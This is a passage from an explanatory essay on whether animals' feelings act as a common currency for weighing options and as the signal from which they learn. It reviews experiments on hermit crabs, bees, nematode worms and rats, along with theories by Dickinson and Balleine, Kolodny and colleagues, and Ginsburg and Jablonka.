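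This is a good reason to expect a common scale in animals with many options, but a weaker reason to expect the scale to consist of feelings. Veit answers that the felt aspect of an evaluation constitutes its function, which is to matter to the organism. He allows that this narrows but does not close the gap between brain processes and experience. The gap seems wider than he suggests, because any signal that rose and fell in the right way would let an animal compare its options, whether or not the signal was felt. Mikhalevich objects that accounts of this kind may show only that valence is an adaptation. If valence can occur unfelt, that would not make feeling an adaptation too.

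### Would a hermit crab leave its shell?

Brown and Birch reserve the term "motivational trade-off" for cases in which the animal itself balances conflicting motives when it chooses. Often natural selection has done the balancing in advance, and the animal follows a fixed rule. Parasitoid wasps, for example, lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. In some species, the chance that a wasp leaves depends on how many hosts she has met there. This rule comes close to the best policy on average, without the wasp ever having to compare the two patches.

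Hermit crabs seem to do more than this. They live in empty snail shells, which protect them from predators, and they rarely abandon one without another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments in which he and his colleagues gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one, some crabs were in a species of shell that hermit crabs prefer and others were in a less popular one. The shocks came every two seconds, each at a higher voltage than the last. Most of the crabs got out, at an average of 17.7 volts from the preferred shells and 14.99 volts from the others.

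Elwood argues that a reflex would have been the same in either shell. The crabs' first reactions in the same experiment support this. According to *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, they began by withdrawing or "shrugging" when shocked, and the kind of shell did not affect the voltage at which they did so. The crabs therefore seem to have reacted first by reflex, whatever the quality of the shell, and then made a decision that depended on it.

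The effects also outlasted the shocks. In another experiment, crabs received ten shocks of 8 volts, and most stayed in their shells. Twenty seconds later the experimenters offered them a new shell of the same species. The shocked crabs approached it sooner than unshocked crabs, probed it less before going in, and were more likely to take it. Elwood's team found similar changes when they waited 24 hours before offering the shell.

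A third experiment tested how crabs responded to shocks when they smelled danger. The voltage rose by one volt every ten seconds until the crab left its shell or the shock reached 25 volts. In water that smelled of a predator, 41 per cent of the crabs left, against 80 per cent with the smell of a harmless animal and 95 per cent with no added smell. So the crabs took the danger into account, but perhaps not by simple addition. If the smell had added the same amount of fear for every crab, those that left should have done so at higher voltages. Elwood reports no difference in the voltage at which they left, although the 25-volt limit may have hidden one. Brown and Birch say the crabs needed a higher voltage when they smelled a predator, which does not match Elwood's account of his own experiment. It looks as though the smell kept some crabs from leaving at all and made little difference to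 the rest.

Elwood says that none of this proves that the crabs feel pain. The crabs were responding to shocks as they happened, whereas the animal in the worked example has to weigh a danger it has not yet met. Bumblebees come closer to doing this. Gibbons and colleagues, whose work Brown and Birch discuss, let bees choose between a heated feeder with sweeter sugar water and an unheated one. When the sugar was equal, the bees overwhelmingly avoided the heat, and when the heated feeder was much sweeter, most put up with it. They chose before landing, so they must have relied on what they had learned. In a follow-up with only ten bees, the pattern of landings was the same even when the feeders were empty.

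### A trade-off in three neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also appears to balance rewards against risks. Experimenters place a harmful barrier, made of copper ions or concentrated fructose, between the worm and a smell that usually signals food. The worm is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, when the barrier is weaker, and when it has not eaten for a few hours.

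Biologists can explain much of this neuron by neuron. As Brown and Birch describe it, one pair of sensory neurons responds to the food smell, which favours going forward, and another responds to the fructose, which favours turning back. A neuron further along receives both signals and in effect adds them up. Some of these decisions need only three neurons. In well-fed worms, a feedback loop strengthens the danger signal, and hunger works partly by suppressing that loop. The worm reacts to the chemicals directly, with no sign that it represents the food itself or its own condition as a whole. A crab, by contrast, can combine a shell's fit, weight, size and colour, using sight, touch and memory.

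Simple animals can also make smooth trade-offs. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms devalued food that was hard to eat, as economic models predict. A plausible mechanism was that worms leave patches of different food at different rates. Cabanac took the smoothness of rats' choices as a sign of a felt common currency, but it is weak evidence of feeling, since an animal with a few hundred neurons can make similar choices.

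Zalucki and colleagues (2023) conclude from the worm's circuits that motivational trade-offs are not a criterion for subjective experience in worms. They also question whether experience can explain any behaviour whose neural basis we know. If this means that a complete neural explanation rules out feeling, it goes too far, because we may one day have such an explanation of human behaviour and would still feel pain. The worm's circuit is evidence against feeling because it is so simple, not because we understand it.

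### One number or several?

Insects have a brain of up to about a million neurons, and a foraging bee has a harder problem than the worm. She must choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators, save enough energy to get home and allow for what her colony needs. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, argue that consciousness arises from the way in which brains solve this problem. (This is Colin Klein, not the Klein who defended James.)

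They propose that the brain has an interface that puts information from the senses, the state of the body and stored knowledge of value into a common framework, then estimates how good each possible action would be. In insects, they locate this interface in two connected regions. The central complex tracks the animal's heading and corrects for its own movements, and the mushroom bodies store the learned value of things. Hunger changes the output of the mushroom bodies, so signs of food attract a fly only when it needs to eat.

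Unlike Cabanac, Klein and Barron doubt that a brain should reduce every kind of reward to one number, so their interface gives each action a list of values. For the thirsty animal, the pool might score 9 for relief and −5 for fear, and the bushes 3 for food and 0 for fear. A separate process then picks an action. If it adds the values, the animal goes to the pool. If it first excludes any action with a fear value below −4, the animal stays under cover however thirsty it becomes. This second rule would fit the crabs that would not leave their shells when they smelled a predator. Klein and Barron leave the choice of rule open and suggest that it may vary with species or mood.

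On this view, feelings present the options and a later process chooses between them. Feelings could still affect behaviour, but the need to settle on one action would no longer be a reason to expect a single felt scale. Klein and Barron also start by assuming that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is sufficient for consciousness. They argue that the interface gives an animal a point of view and makes things good or bad for it. This may be a reasonable account of a simple mind, but it does not independently show that comparing needs requires feeling.

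### Which trade-offs need feeling?

Even bacteria weigh good things against bad, presumably without feeling anything. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new direction. An enzyme inside the cell controls how often it tumbles. Attractants such as sugars lower the enzyme's activity and repellents raise it, so a cell that meets both at once responds to the balance between them. The level of one signalling protein therefore serves as a common scale of sorts.

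A common scale does not by itself require feeling, so a defender of the hypothesis has to say which trade-offs do. Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Mikhalevich quotes, points to bacteria as evidence that evaluations need not be felt, and suggests that feeling came with the ability to learn what one's own actions bring about. Klein and Barron exclude nematode worms because their drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another, without a common framework. Brown and Birch look for several features at once, including representing things in the world, combining information from different senses and times, and influencing attention and memory. They find some of these in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees, and none in nematode worms.

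These are sensible places to look, but they all describe more elaborate processing, and none explains why that processing has to be felt. Brown and Birch make the difficulty clear by listing seven ways an animal might make a trade-off. Here is how each would apply to the animal at the pool.

| Mechanism | How the animal chooses | Does it involve feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers its thirst and fear along with whatever else it knows | Yes |
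| Automatic affective competition | It feels thirst and fear together, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
| Attention capture | Thirst and fear compete before either is felt, and the animal feels and acts on the winner | Yes |
| Affectively learned habits | Earlier pleasures and pains have trained it when to drink | Yes, though perhaps only in the past |
| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another until one controls behaviour | No |
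| Unconsciously learned habits | An unfelt reward signal has trained it when to drink | No |
| Fixed decision rule | It follows an inherited rule | No |

The same animal might walk to the same pool in all seven cases, but experiments could tell some of them apart. For instance, if present pain holds attention more strongly than remembered pain, a bee already sitting on a hot feeder should need more sugar to put up with the heat than a bee choosing from memory. But Brown and Birch warn against treating this as a general test for feeling, since people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

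Pain may also be bad at the job Cabanac gave it, because it seizes attention. It makes people worse at telling high tones from low ones and at remembering which letter appeared two places back in a sequence. People in pain also take more risks and care more about immediate rewards. Someone deciding whether to have an operation would probably think better with a scan of the problem than with the agony it causes. Brown and Birch suggest in reply that pain may hinder careful thought while supporting an older and faster way of deciding, in which feelings drive the animal's behaviour. This seems plausible for a crab, but it changes the hypothesis, because a feeling that crowds out others works more as an alarm than as a value to be weighed against them.

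The most useful evidence would come from people. Vision researchers can compare what people do with an image they consciously see and with one they process without awareness. Brown and Birch are not sure that anyone has tried a similar test of whether people can balance a reward against a harm just as well when they feel neither. Such a test is difficult because nobody has a reliable way to make people evaluate the reward and harm without feeling them.

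## Feelings as the signal from which animals learn

The animal that chooses between the pool and the bushes must already have some idea of what drinking and eating are worth to it. Natural selection could have supplied some of this knowledge, but not for foods and places its ancestors never met. The bumblebees that put up with a hot feeder for sweeter sugar water had learned which feeder was which. On the feedback account, they learned this because each visit felt good or bad, and the feeling changed the value they stored for the feeder.

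### The simplest learning rule

A single line of arithmetic can describe learning of this kind.

new value = old value + rate × (outcome − old value)

The old value is how good the animal expects something, such as a food, to be, and the outcome is how good it turns out to be. The difference between them is the prediction error. The rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the animal corrects at once. If the food is exactly as good as expected, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* connects this kind of updating with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of conditioning, and with the hypothesis that dopamine-releasing neurons signal the prediction error.

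Suppose a rat first eats a new food when it is full, and stores a value of 1 for it. When the rat is hungry, the food is worth 4. The rule changes a value only when an outcome arrives, so the hungry rat still expects 1 and makes little effort to get the food. If the learning rate is 0.5, each taste while hungry closes half of the remaining gap. The first moves the value to 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 2.5, the second to 3.25 and the third to 3.625.

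Feeling is supposed to enter learning through the value of the outcome. Sugar is only a chemical, and something has to give it a value of 1 for a full rat and 4 for a hungry one. Cabanac observed that the same stimulus is more or less pleasant depending on the state of the body, which suggests that the 4 is how good the sugar tastes to the hungry rat. This fits the proposal in *The value of consciousness* that feelings signal adaptive value.

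If so, a change in bodily need should not affect the stored value until the animal has felt the outcome in its new state. Anything that alters the feeling at that moment should also alter the stored value. Psychologists have tested both predictions in rats.

### Watermelons in Palermo

*Hedonics* (Dickinson and Balleine, 2010), a chapter of the book *Pleasures of the Brain*, opens with a story from Anthony Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. One hot afternoon he ate watermelon for the first time, at a market, and found it delicious. That evening he drank too much red wine and was horribly sick. A couple of days later he was thirsty and went back for more watermelon. The sight of the slices made him briefly queasy, but he remembered how good they had been and dismissed the feeling. Then he tasted one and found it disgusting, and he has never knowingly eaten watermelon since.

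A single bout of sickness can create a strong aversion to a new flavour eaten hours earlier, which is why Dickinson became averse to the watermelon and not to the familiar wine. He had the aversion by the next morning, but he still wanted watermelon until he tasted it.

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine repeated the episode with rats in 1991. Thirsty rats learned in one session to press a lever for sugar water, which they had never tasted before. The experimenters then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats mildly ill. When the rats next had the lever, they pressed it as readily as if they had never been ill. A second group was treated the same way but tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage between the illness and the test, and these rats hardly pressed the lever.

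Neither group received sugar water during the test, because rats that tasted it would have learned on the spot. When the first group later earned some, they stopped pressing at once. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture slides, describes further groups that rule out simpler explanations. Some rats tasted only water between the illness and the test, and others became ill too long after the sugar water to connect the two. Pressing fell only when illness had followed the sugar water promptly and the rats had then tasted it again.

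The separate cage matters because it contained no lever. If the rats had stored a value only for pressing the lever, a nasty taste elsewhere could not have changed it. They must have stored a value for the sugar water itself and known that the lever produced it. Dickinson and Balleine call such behaviour goal-directed and contrast it with habit. Rats that have pressed a lever for a very long time go on pressing it even after the food has lost its value, as though responding to the sight of the lever rather than the prospect of food.

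Hunger has the same delayed effect as illness. In 1992 Balleine trained some rats to press for a new food when they were hungry and others when they were well fed. When he switched each group to the opposite state, the rats kept pressing at roughly their old rate unless they had already eaten that food in their new state. The newly hungry rats, like the one in the worked example, had an out-of-date stored value. The newly fed rats had the opposite problem and worked too hard for food they no longer needed. Dickinson and Balleine call the missing step incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is now worth by experiencing it in its present bodily state.

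### Feeling as a go-between

Dickinson and Balleine think that two systems control an animal's behaviour. One consists of reflexes and habits, which bodily needs affect directly. For example, a rat makes one set of mouth movements to sweet tastes and another to bitter ones, and after it has run short of salt, its reaction to very salty water reverses at the first taste. The other system makes plans by combining beliefs about what actions bring about with values for the results. It has no direct access to hunger, thirst or sickness, so a hungry animal has to learn that food is worth more to it.

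They propose that conscious feeling connects the two. When the rat tastes sugar water again, the reflex system produces a sick reaction, which the rat feels as disgust while it perceives the sugar water. Because the perception and the disgust occur together in consciousness, the planning system assigns sugar water a low value.

Experiments with drugs support the idea that an animal's reaction when it tastes a food affects how much it later works for that food. Balleine and colleagues gave rats the anti-nausea drug ondansetron before letting them taste again the sugar water they had drunk before becoming ill. These rats later pressed the lever more than rats that had tasted it again without the drug. Another drug, midazolam, increases rats' favourable reactions to tastes, and well-fed rats that had eaten a food under midazolam later pressed more for it than rats that had eaten it without the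 drug.

Ondansetron made no difference if the rats received it only at the test. So whatever the drug blocks seems to matter when the rat assigns the value, not when it uses it. This goes against the neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, on which we choose partly by reliving the bodily feelings that an option once gave us. Dickinson and Balleine hold that pleasure and disgust set the values. Unlike Cabanac, they think a plan can then draw on those values without the animal feeling anything.

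The arrangement lets a rat work hard for something that will make it gag, which looks inefficient. But *An Interface Problem*, another set of lecture slides, quotes a 1994 paper in which the two psychologists saw an advantage in it, because "goal-directed actions are liberated from the tyranny of primary motivation". If hunger directly raised the value of every way of getting food, an animal might keep dropping its plans as its stomach emptied, whereas an animal that learns from its own reactions can pursue what it has found worth having.

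The drug experiments are good evidence that the reaction to the taste affects the stored value, but weaker evidence that the rat has to feel the reaction. Ondansetron acts on nerve cells, so it would presumably block an unfelt sickness signal as well as a felt one. Dickinson and Balleine accept that an unconscious converter could have done the job, much as a sensor in a factory turns the pressure in a tank into a number for a computer. They claim that evolution happened to use consciousness instead, by what they call a "mysterious" neural process.

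### Dead Sea salt

Rats do not always need to taste something again before they want it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths through a tube, since rats won't usually drink it. Before each squirt, the same metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before squirts of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

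After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out, so the rats had almost certainly never been in this state before. The next day the salt lever came out again, but no salt followed. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change.

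Until then, the rats had always found strong salt disgusting. The experimenters let them taste it only later that day, and their mouth movements showed that they now liked it. After several days of normal salt levels, the rats were much less attracted to the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

The learning rule cannot produce this. If the rats had stored −4 for the salt lever, that number should have stayed at −4 until pleasant tastes of salt began to raise it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, call this kind of learning model-free, because the animal stores a number without any record of how it arose. They argue that the salt rats must also have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, separately from how nasty that taste had been. A brain that kept this information could recalculate the lever's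 value from the predicted taste and the body's current need. This would also explain why only the salt lever became attractive, since the rats could not have worked out which lever to revalue from a stored number alone.

So animals do not always have to feel the new value of an outcome before they act on it, which is a problem for the strongest version of the feedback account. The rats may still have looked forward to the salt, since in more than 80 per cent of them the salt lever itself eventually set off the tongue and paw movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. But if they did, their brains had already revalued the salt, and the pleasant feeling resulted from that change rather than teaching them the new value.

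### How far away the reward is

These two sets of results may be compatible. The rats gained nothing by approaching the salt lever, because it was not salty and pressing it never delivered salt. They were responding to a signal, whereas Balleine's rats were working to obtain food. Dickinson and Balleine could therefore attribute the sudden attraction to the reflex system, which bodily needs affect directly, and limit incentive learning to plans.

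The division is not quite that clean. Dayan and Berridge list older experiments in which rats newly short of salt worked for things they had learned to associate with it, even though they had not particularly wanted those things before. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also cites evidence that rats work harder for salt the first time they run short of it. Wild animals often lack salt, so selection may have built in a direct link between sodium shortage and the value of salty things, which would leave the rats little to learn.

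How close an action comes to the reward also seems to matter. Robert Rescorla had found that rats did less of an action that earned a food if illness had followed that food, even when they had not tasted it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that the action Rescorla measured had been the last movement before eating. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They injected half of the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after their one session with the sugar, and the other half six hours later. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first.

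In a second experiment, every rat had the injection straight after the sugar. Half then tasted sugar water again, and the rest had plain water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that cues close to the reward directly control the last action, while earlier actions depend on the reward's value as the animal has experienced it. The salt lever fits this pattern, since salt followed it almost immediately.

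Dayan and Berridge offer another explanation of why rats sometimes go on seeking a food that would now disgust them. With long practice, a rat's idea of the food may change from a particular taste to something like "tasty food", which an aversion to the particular taste would not affect. This would not explain the behaviour of Dickinson and Balleine's first rats very well, because they had pressed for sugar water in only one session.

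If tasting is needed mainly for actions several steps away from a reward, feeling has a narrower role than the feedback account usually gives it. It would supply values to an animal that makes plans, but would not be needed for simple attraction and avoidance.

### Licking without seeking

Normally, when a hungry rat eats sugar, the sugar seems to taste better than it did when the rat was full, and the rat works harder for it afterwards. Dickinson and Balleine's theory implies that the better taste causes the extra effort. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues, including Balleine, tried to separate the two effects in *Distinct opioid circuits determine the palatability and the desirability of rewarding events* (2009).

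They put naloxone, which blocks the receptors for the brain's own opioids, into one of three brain regions. Two of these, the shell of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, contain small areas where added opioids make rats react more favourably to sweetness. The third was the basolateral amygdala, which other experiments had linked to learning what rewards are worth. The main experiment had three stages.

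1. Rats that had gone only two hours without food learned to press a "seeking" lever. This gave them access to another lever, which delivered sugar solution.
2. Half of the rats then went 23 hours without food, while the other half stayed on two. Each rat received naloxone or an inactive fluid in one brain region, followed by 30 free servings of sugar over 40 minutes. An instrument recorded how fast it licked.
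3. The next day, without any drug, the rats had the levers for four minutes but received no sugar.

Hungry rats that had received the inactive fluid licked faster than less hungry rats, and sought the sugar more the next day. Naloxone disrupted one effect or the other, depending on where it was given.

| Region that received naloxone | Did hunger still make rats lick faster? | Did hungry rats still seek more the next day? |
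|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens shell | No | Yes |
| Ventral pallidum | No | Yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | No |

The team then gave rats naloxone in the amygdala just before the lever test, instead of before they ate the sugar. This did not affect how much the rats sought the sugar, so the drug seems to interfere with storing the new value rather than using it. This agrees with the earlier finding that an anti-nausea drug had an effect at the tasting but not at the test.

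In another experiment, the rats were hungry throughout and pressed for sugar with naloxone already in the amygdala. At first, pressing earned nothing and the drug had no effect. Once the sugar started coming, the rats pressed less, but only after about 12 minutes, when they had earned an average of 24 rewards. The learning rule predicts roughly this pattern if naloxone lowers the outcome without changing the old value, because the value then drops a little with each reward. The same drug in the accumbens shell, the ventral pallidum or a neighbouring part of the amygdala did not reduce pressing.

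The evidence is less tidy than it looks in the table. The accumbens experiment used only 16 rats and the pallidum experiment only 18. In the pallidum, the key test of whether naloxone changed the effect of hunger on licking fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.09). The team also compared how well the data fitted an increase in licking and no increase. No increase was only about twice as probable for rats given naloxone in the accumbens shell, and about three times as probable for those given it in the pallidum. The amygdala result seems firmer, since the team repeated it with a second group of 26 rats.

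### What lick rate measures

The experiment bears on feeling only if lick rate reflects how much a rat enjoys the sugar. There are reasons to think it does. Hungry people rate food as more pleasant, hungry rats lick faster, and lick rate gives similar results to the facial reactions that other researchers measure. But a hungry rat might lick faster because it is in a hurry, and naloxone might slow the rat's licking movements without making the sugar less pleasant.

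*Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) defines pleasure as a "liking" reaction to reward. Researchers can look for this reaction in a rat, but the definition leaves open whether the rat feels anything when it reacts, so even a good measure of the reaction might not measure the feeling.

If lick rate tracks felt pleasure, the results count against Dickinson and Balleine's theory, because some rats came to value sugar more without enjoying it more, and others enjoyed it more without coming to value it more. Wassum and colleagues conclude that the value that guides seeking does not depend on the pleasure that the accumbens and pallidum control.

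A defender could reply that the felt pleasure depends on the amygdala and that licking shows only the reflex. That is possible, but the argument that midazolam raises value by increasing pleasure relies on similar reactions, so someone who stops treating the reactions as a sign of pleasure also loses much of the evidence for the theory. Wassum and colleagues mention another possibility, that a third system signals the value of food to both circuits. If the feeling arose there, it could contribute to licking and seeking separately, but they have no direct evidence for such a system.

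### A reward that nobody feels

The learning rule would work just as well if the outcome were a number that nobody felt. Computer programs already learn this way. In reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function that turns events into numbers, and the program adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman (2021), in *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain*, give the example of a self-driving car with a reward function that favours avoiding danger. Such a system, which they call an "AI zombie", could avoid danger well, apparently without any role for feeling.

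The same is true of the hungry rat. Cells on its tongue detect the sugar, other signals track how long it has gone without food, and a circuit could combine them to produce a 4. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* does something similar for salt by building the animal's bodily state into the calculation of value, without needing to include feeling. Kolodny and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to suppose that animals are better motivated if they feel and care about outcomes, because a designer could tie motivation directly to the outcomes.

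This seems to refute the claim that learning from consequences requires feeling, but not the claim that animals in fact learn by feeling. Hearts evolved to pump blood, even though a mechanical pump can do the same job. Likewise, if the signal in a rat's brain that registers how good sugar is happens to be felt, then rats learn by feeling, even if cars learn some other way. But anyone who argues this has to explain why that signal is felt when so many other signals in the brain are not. The argument would be stronger if feeling accompanied some kind of learning that unfelt signals could not support. People seem able to learn a little from cues they do not consciously see, and Ginsburg and Jablonka tie consciousness to a much more open-ended kind of learning than the rule above allows.

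### Pain as the price of a bid

Kolodny and colleagues grant that reflexes and unfelt signals could do everything people usually say pain is for, including identifying which earlier act caused the harm. Because a signal need only carry information, they suggest that pain is instead a burden that keeps other signals reliable.

The idea comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who used it to explain the peacock's tail. A huge tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear, so a peahen can trust it as a sign of quality. Similarly, all the chicks in a nest benefit from food, and a parent cannot see directly which is hungriest. Begging loudly uses energy, so a chick that does not need the food gains less by doing it. In both cases, the burden of signalling makes it not worth exaggerating.

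Kolodny and colleagues apply this inside a single brain. They borrow a design from reinforcement learning in which a "critic" evaluates outcomes and several "actors" each hold a plan for a particular kind of situation. The actors bid for control of the body, and each bid uses up some of the actor's reserve of confidence, whether or not it wins. This reserve is separate from the record of rewards that drives ordinary learning. It grows when the actor's plan goes well and shrinks when the plan goes badly. They hypothesize that pain is how we experience the loss of confidence from bidding.

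Their main example is someone reaching into a bramble bush for blackberries. With made-up numbers, the plan to keep reaching has a reserve of 8, the plan to pull back has a reserve of 2, and the thorns mean that each bid uses up 3. Only the first plan has enough to bid, so the hand goes on through the thorns and the plan's reserve falls to 5. If the berries are sweet, the plan might get back 4 and end with 9, so the person will be readier to push through brambles next time. If the berries are sour, the plan gets nothing back and stays at 5. Another such failure leaves it with 2, which is too little for another bid of 3, so a plan that repeatedly brings less reward than predicted soon loses the ability to bid.

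Kolodny and colleagues give two reasons why one part of a brain might need protecting from another, even though they live or die together. The plans are rivals, and costs can also reduce mistakes between parties who have the same interests. The first reason makes sense if a plan grows stronger whenever it gets control, because learning would then favour plans that bid too high. Kolodny and colleagues place the actors in loops that run between the cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The mouse has about 50 such loops. If they are right, these loops should carry a record of confidence, separate from the reward signals, that pain drains and pleasant outcomes refill. Researchers could test this prediction, which is a strength of the proposal.

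However, pain often hurts when there is nothing to bid for. Someone lying awake with a toothache may have no plan to pursue and nothing to decide. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that hurting began with the bidding and later spread to all bodily damage. This might be true, but the theory would then not specifically explain many of the worst pains.

It is also hard to see why the cost has to be felt. A peacock's tail works because it is heavy, whether or not the peacock feels the weight. In the blackberry example, the reserve falls from 8 to 5, and the next contest depends only on the 5. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists the mechanism as computational steps and adds that the cost "is experienced as pain", but someone could program every step without that remark.

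Kolodny and colleagues raise the question themselves, but they appeal to their own Dynamical Emergence Theory instead of arguing that the cost must be felt. On that theory, experience just is a certain structure in the way a system's states unfold, so bearing the cost in the right way would itself be a feeling. They say that pain doesn't necessarily work better than simply wiring the critic to suppress the plan that failed. Pain may have evolved by chance and then been impossible to lose, as birds may be unable to abandon costly begging once chicks have started to compete. They add that pain lets an animal accept a short-term hurt for a long-term goal, but the reserves of confidence would allow this even if they weren't felt.

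So the cost has a useful function in the theory, and feeling has that function only if it is the same thing as the cost, which is a possible view. But if we may identify a feeling with a useful process in the brain, we could do the same with the simple learning rule and say that pleasure and pain are its outcome term, without any bidding.

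## Open-ended learning and consciousness

A rat can learn the value of a food by correcting a stored number, and it doesn't obviously have to feel anything to do so. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka accept that animals can learn simple things without consciousness, but they link consciousness to a much more powerful ability, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about almost any combination of sights, sounds, smells and actions, and then build further learning on the result.

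"Unlimited" is a slight exaggeration, since every animal's senses and memory restrict what it can learn, but no animal could form all the associations open to it in its lifetime. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat this ability as a sign of minimal consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) defines minimal consciousness as having any sensory experience at all, such as seeing, being in pain or feeling where one's limbs are.

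### Five abilities

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, divide this kind of learning into five abilities.

1. **Compound stimuli.** The animal learns about a pattern of features, such as something black and yellow that buzzes and has a particular smell. Honeybees can learn about visual patterns that combine several features.
2. **Novel stimuli.** The animal learns about things that trigger no inborn reaction and that it has never connected with reward or harm. Goldfish can learn to tell apart patterns that are new to them.
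3. **Second-order conditioning.** Something the animal has already learned about can teach it about something else. A fruit fly that has learned what one smell predicts can then learn about a second smell paired only with the first.
4. **Learning across a time gap.** The cue ends before the outcome begins, so the animal has to retain some trace of it. Rabbits can do this, but damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impairs it.
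5. **Flexible revaluation.** The animal quickly changes the value of a cue or action when circumstances change. Dickinson and Balleine's rats did so when they stopped pressing for sugar water that had come to disgust them.

Birch and colleagues expect these abilities to occur together because, in the wild, each is of little use without the others. An animal that recognises a predator from a glimpse of its tail links the tail to the predator and the predator to danger, which is close to second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns, it usually has to remember one while looking at the other. A predator can move into a good feeding place overnight, so an animal that couldn't revise what it had learned would soon be in danger. If this is right, damage to the hippocampus should impair the other abilities as well as learning across a gap.

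### A method from the origin of life

Ginsburg and Jablonka borrowed their method from research on how life began. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most would accept that something is alive if it has a boundary and a metabolism, stores information, grows, reproduces and eventually dies. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single ability that would require all of these and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce endlessly varied lines of descendants. Anything that evolved this ability by itself must already have been alive.

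Ginsburg and Jablonka listed eight features of consciousness, including perceiving whole objects, attending to some things while ignoring others, valuing the same thing differently in different conditions, and distinguishing what one has caused from what would have happened anyway. Birch and colleagues argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight. For example, an animal that could not tell whether its own landing or the wind had moved a branch would have trouble learning what its actions do.

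They claim that the whole list is enough for consciousness in a living organism, but they don't claim that any item on it is necessary. An animal that lacks this kind of learning may therefore still be conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, say that newborn babies feel hunger before they show much of this learning, because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved to support it. So even on their view, a creature can have feelings before it has learned anything from them.

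### Why conscious events might come one at a time

Jablonka and Ginsburg say that this learning needs a brain organised much as global workspace theory describes. On that theory, many specialised systems, such as those for vision, memory and value, work unconsciously and in parallel. Their results compete, and the winner enters a central network called the workspace. The workspace combines information from different systems and broadcasts it back to them and to the systems that control movement. A result becomes conscious when the workspace broadcasts it. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *The learning-consciousness connection*, describe a minimal version, in which a central unit has two-way connections with units for sensing, moving, remembering and evaluating. They leave out language and rational planning, which they regard as optional additions found in many adult humans. Jablonka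 and Ginsburg think that the counterpart of the hippocampus serves as this central unit in fish.

A workspace of this kind is oddly limited. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* points out that consciousness is slow and handles only one message, or a few, at a time, while unconscious systems handle many at once. A possible reason is Fitch's hypothesis about credit and blame, described by Fitch and colleagues, that conscious events are serial so that the brain can broadcast a decision to all the relevant circuits, which can receive credit or blame when the result is known.

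This might help, for example, when a bird turns over a leaf while shifting its weight, calling and watching a rival, and then finds a grub. If its brain shared the credit equally among the four activities, three-quarters would go to circuits that had nothing to do with the grub. But if the brain had broadcast only the decision to turn over the leaf, the credit could go to the circuits that favoured that decision.

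This explains why consciousness is serial better than it explains why anyone feels anything. A railway station loudspeaker also gives everyone one message at a time without feeling anything. The hypothesis seems to predict that people will credit the wrong act more often when they were unaware of deciding on the right one. This prediction is worth testing with several actions close together in time.

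### From fruit flies to octopuses

Birch and colleagues conjecture that unlimited associative learning exists in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They think it is probably absent in sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes. This classification is very tentative, since biologists have tested few of these species thoroughly, and pond snails have shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes.

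The positive claims are also less secure than they sound. Jablonka and Ginsburg wrote in 2025 that researchers had found the ability in every vertebrate they had tested, but the evidence seems to be for its parts rather than the whole. Even in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, researchers had studied second-order conditioning, learning across time gaps and learning compound patterns separately. When Birch and colleagues wrote, they knew of no experiment that required an animal to do all three together. Fruit flies and honeybees have learned to link a smell to an outcome after what looks like a gap, but it is hard to be sure that the smell has gone when the outcome arrives.

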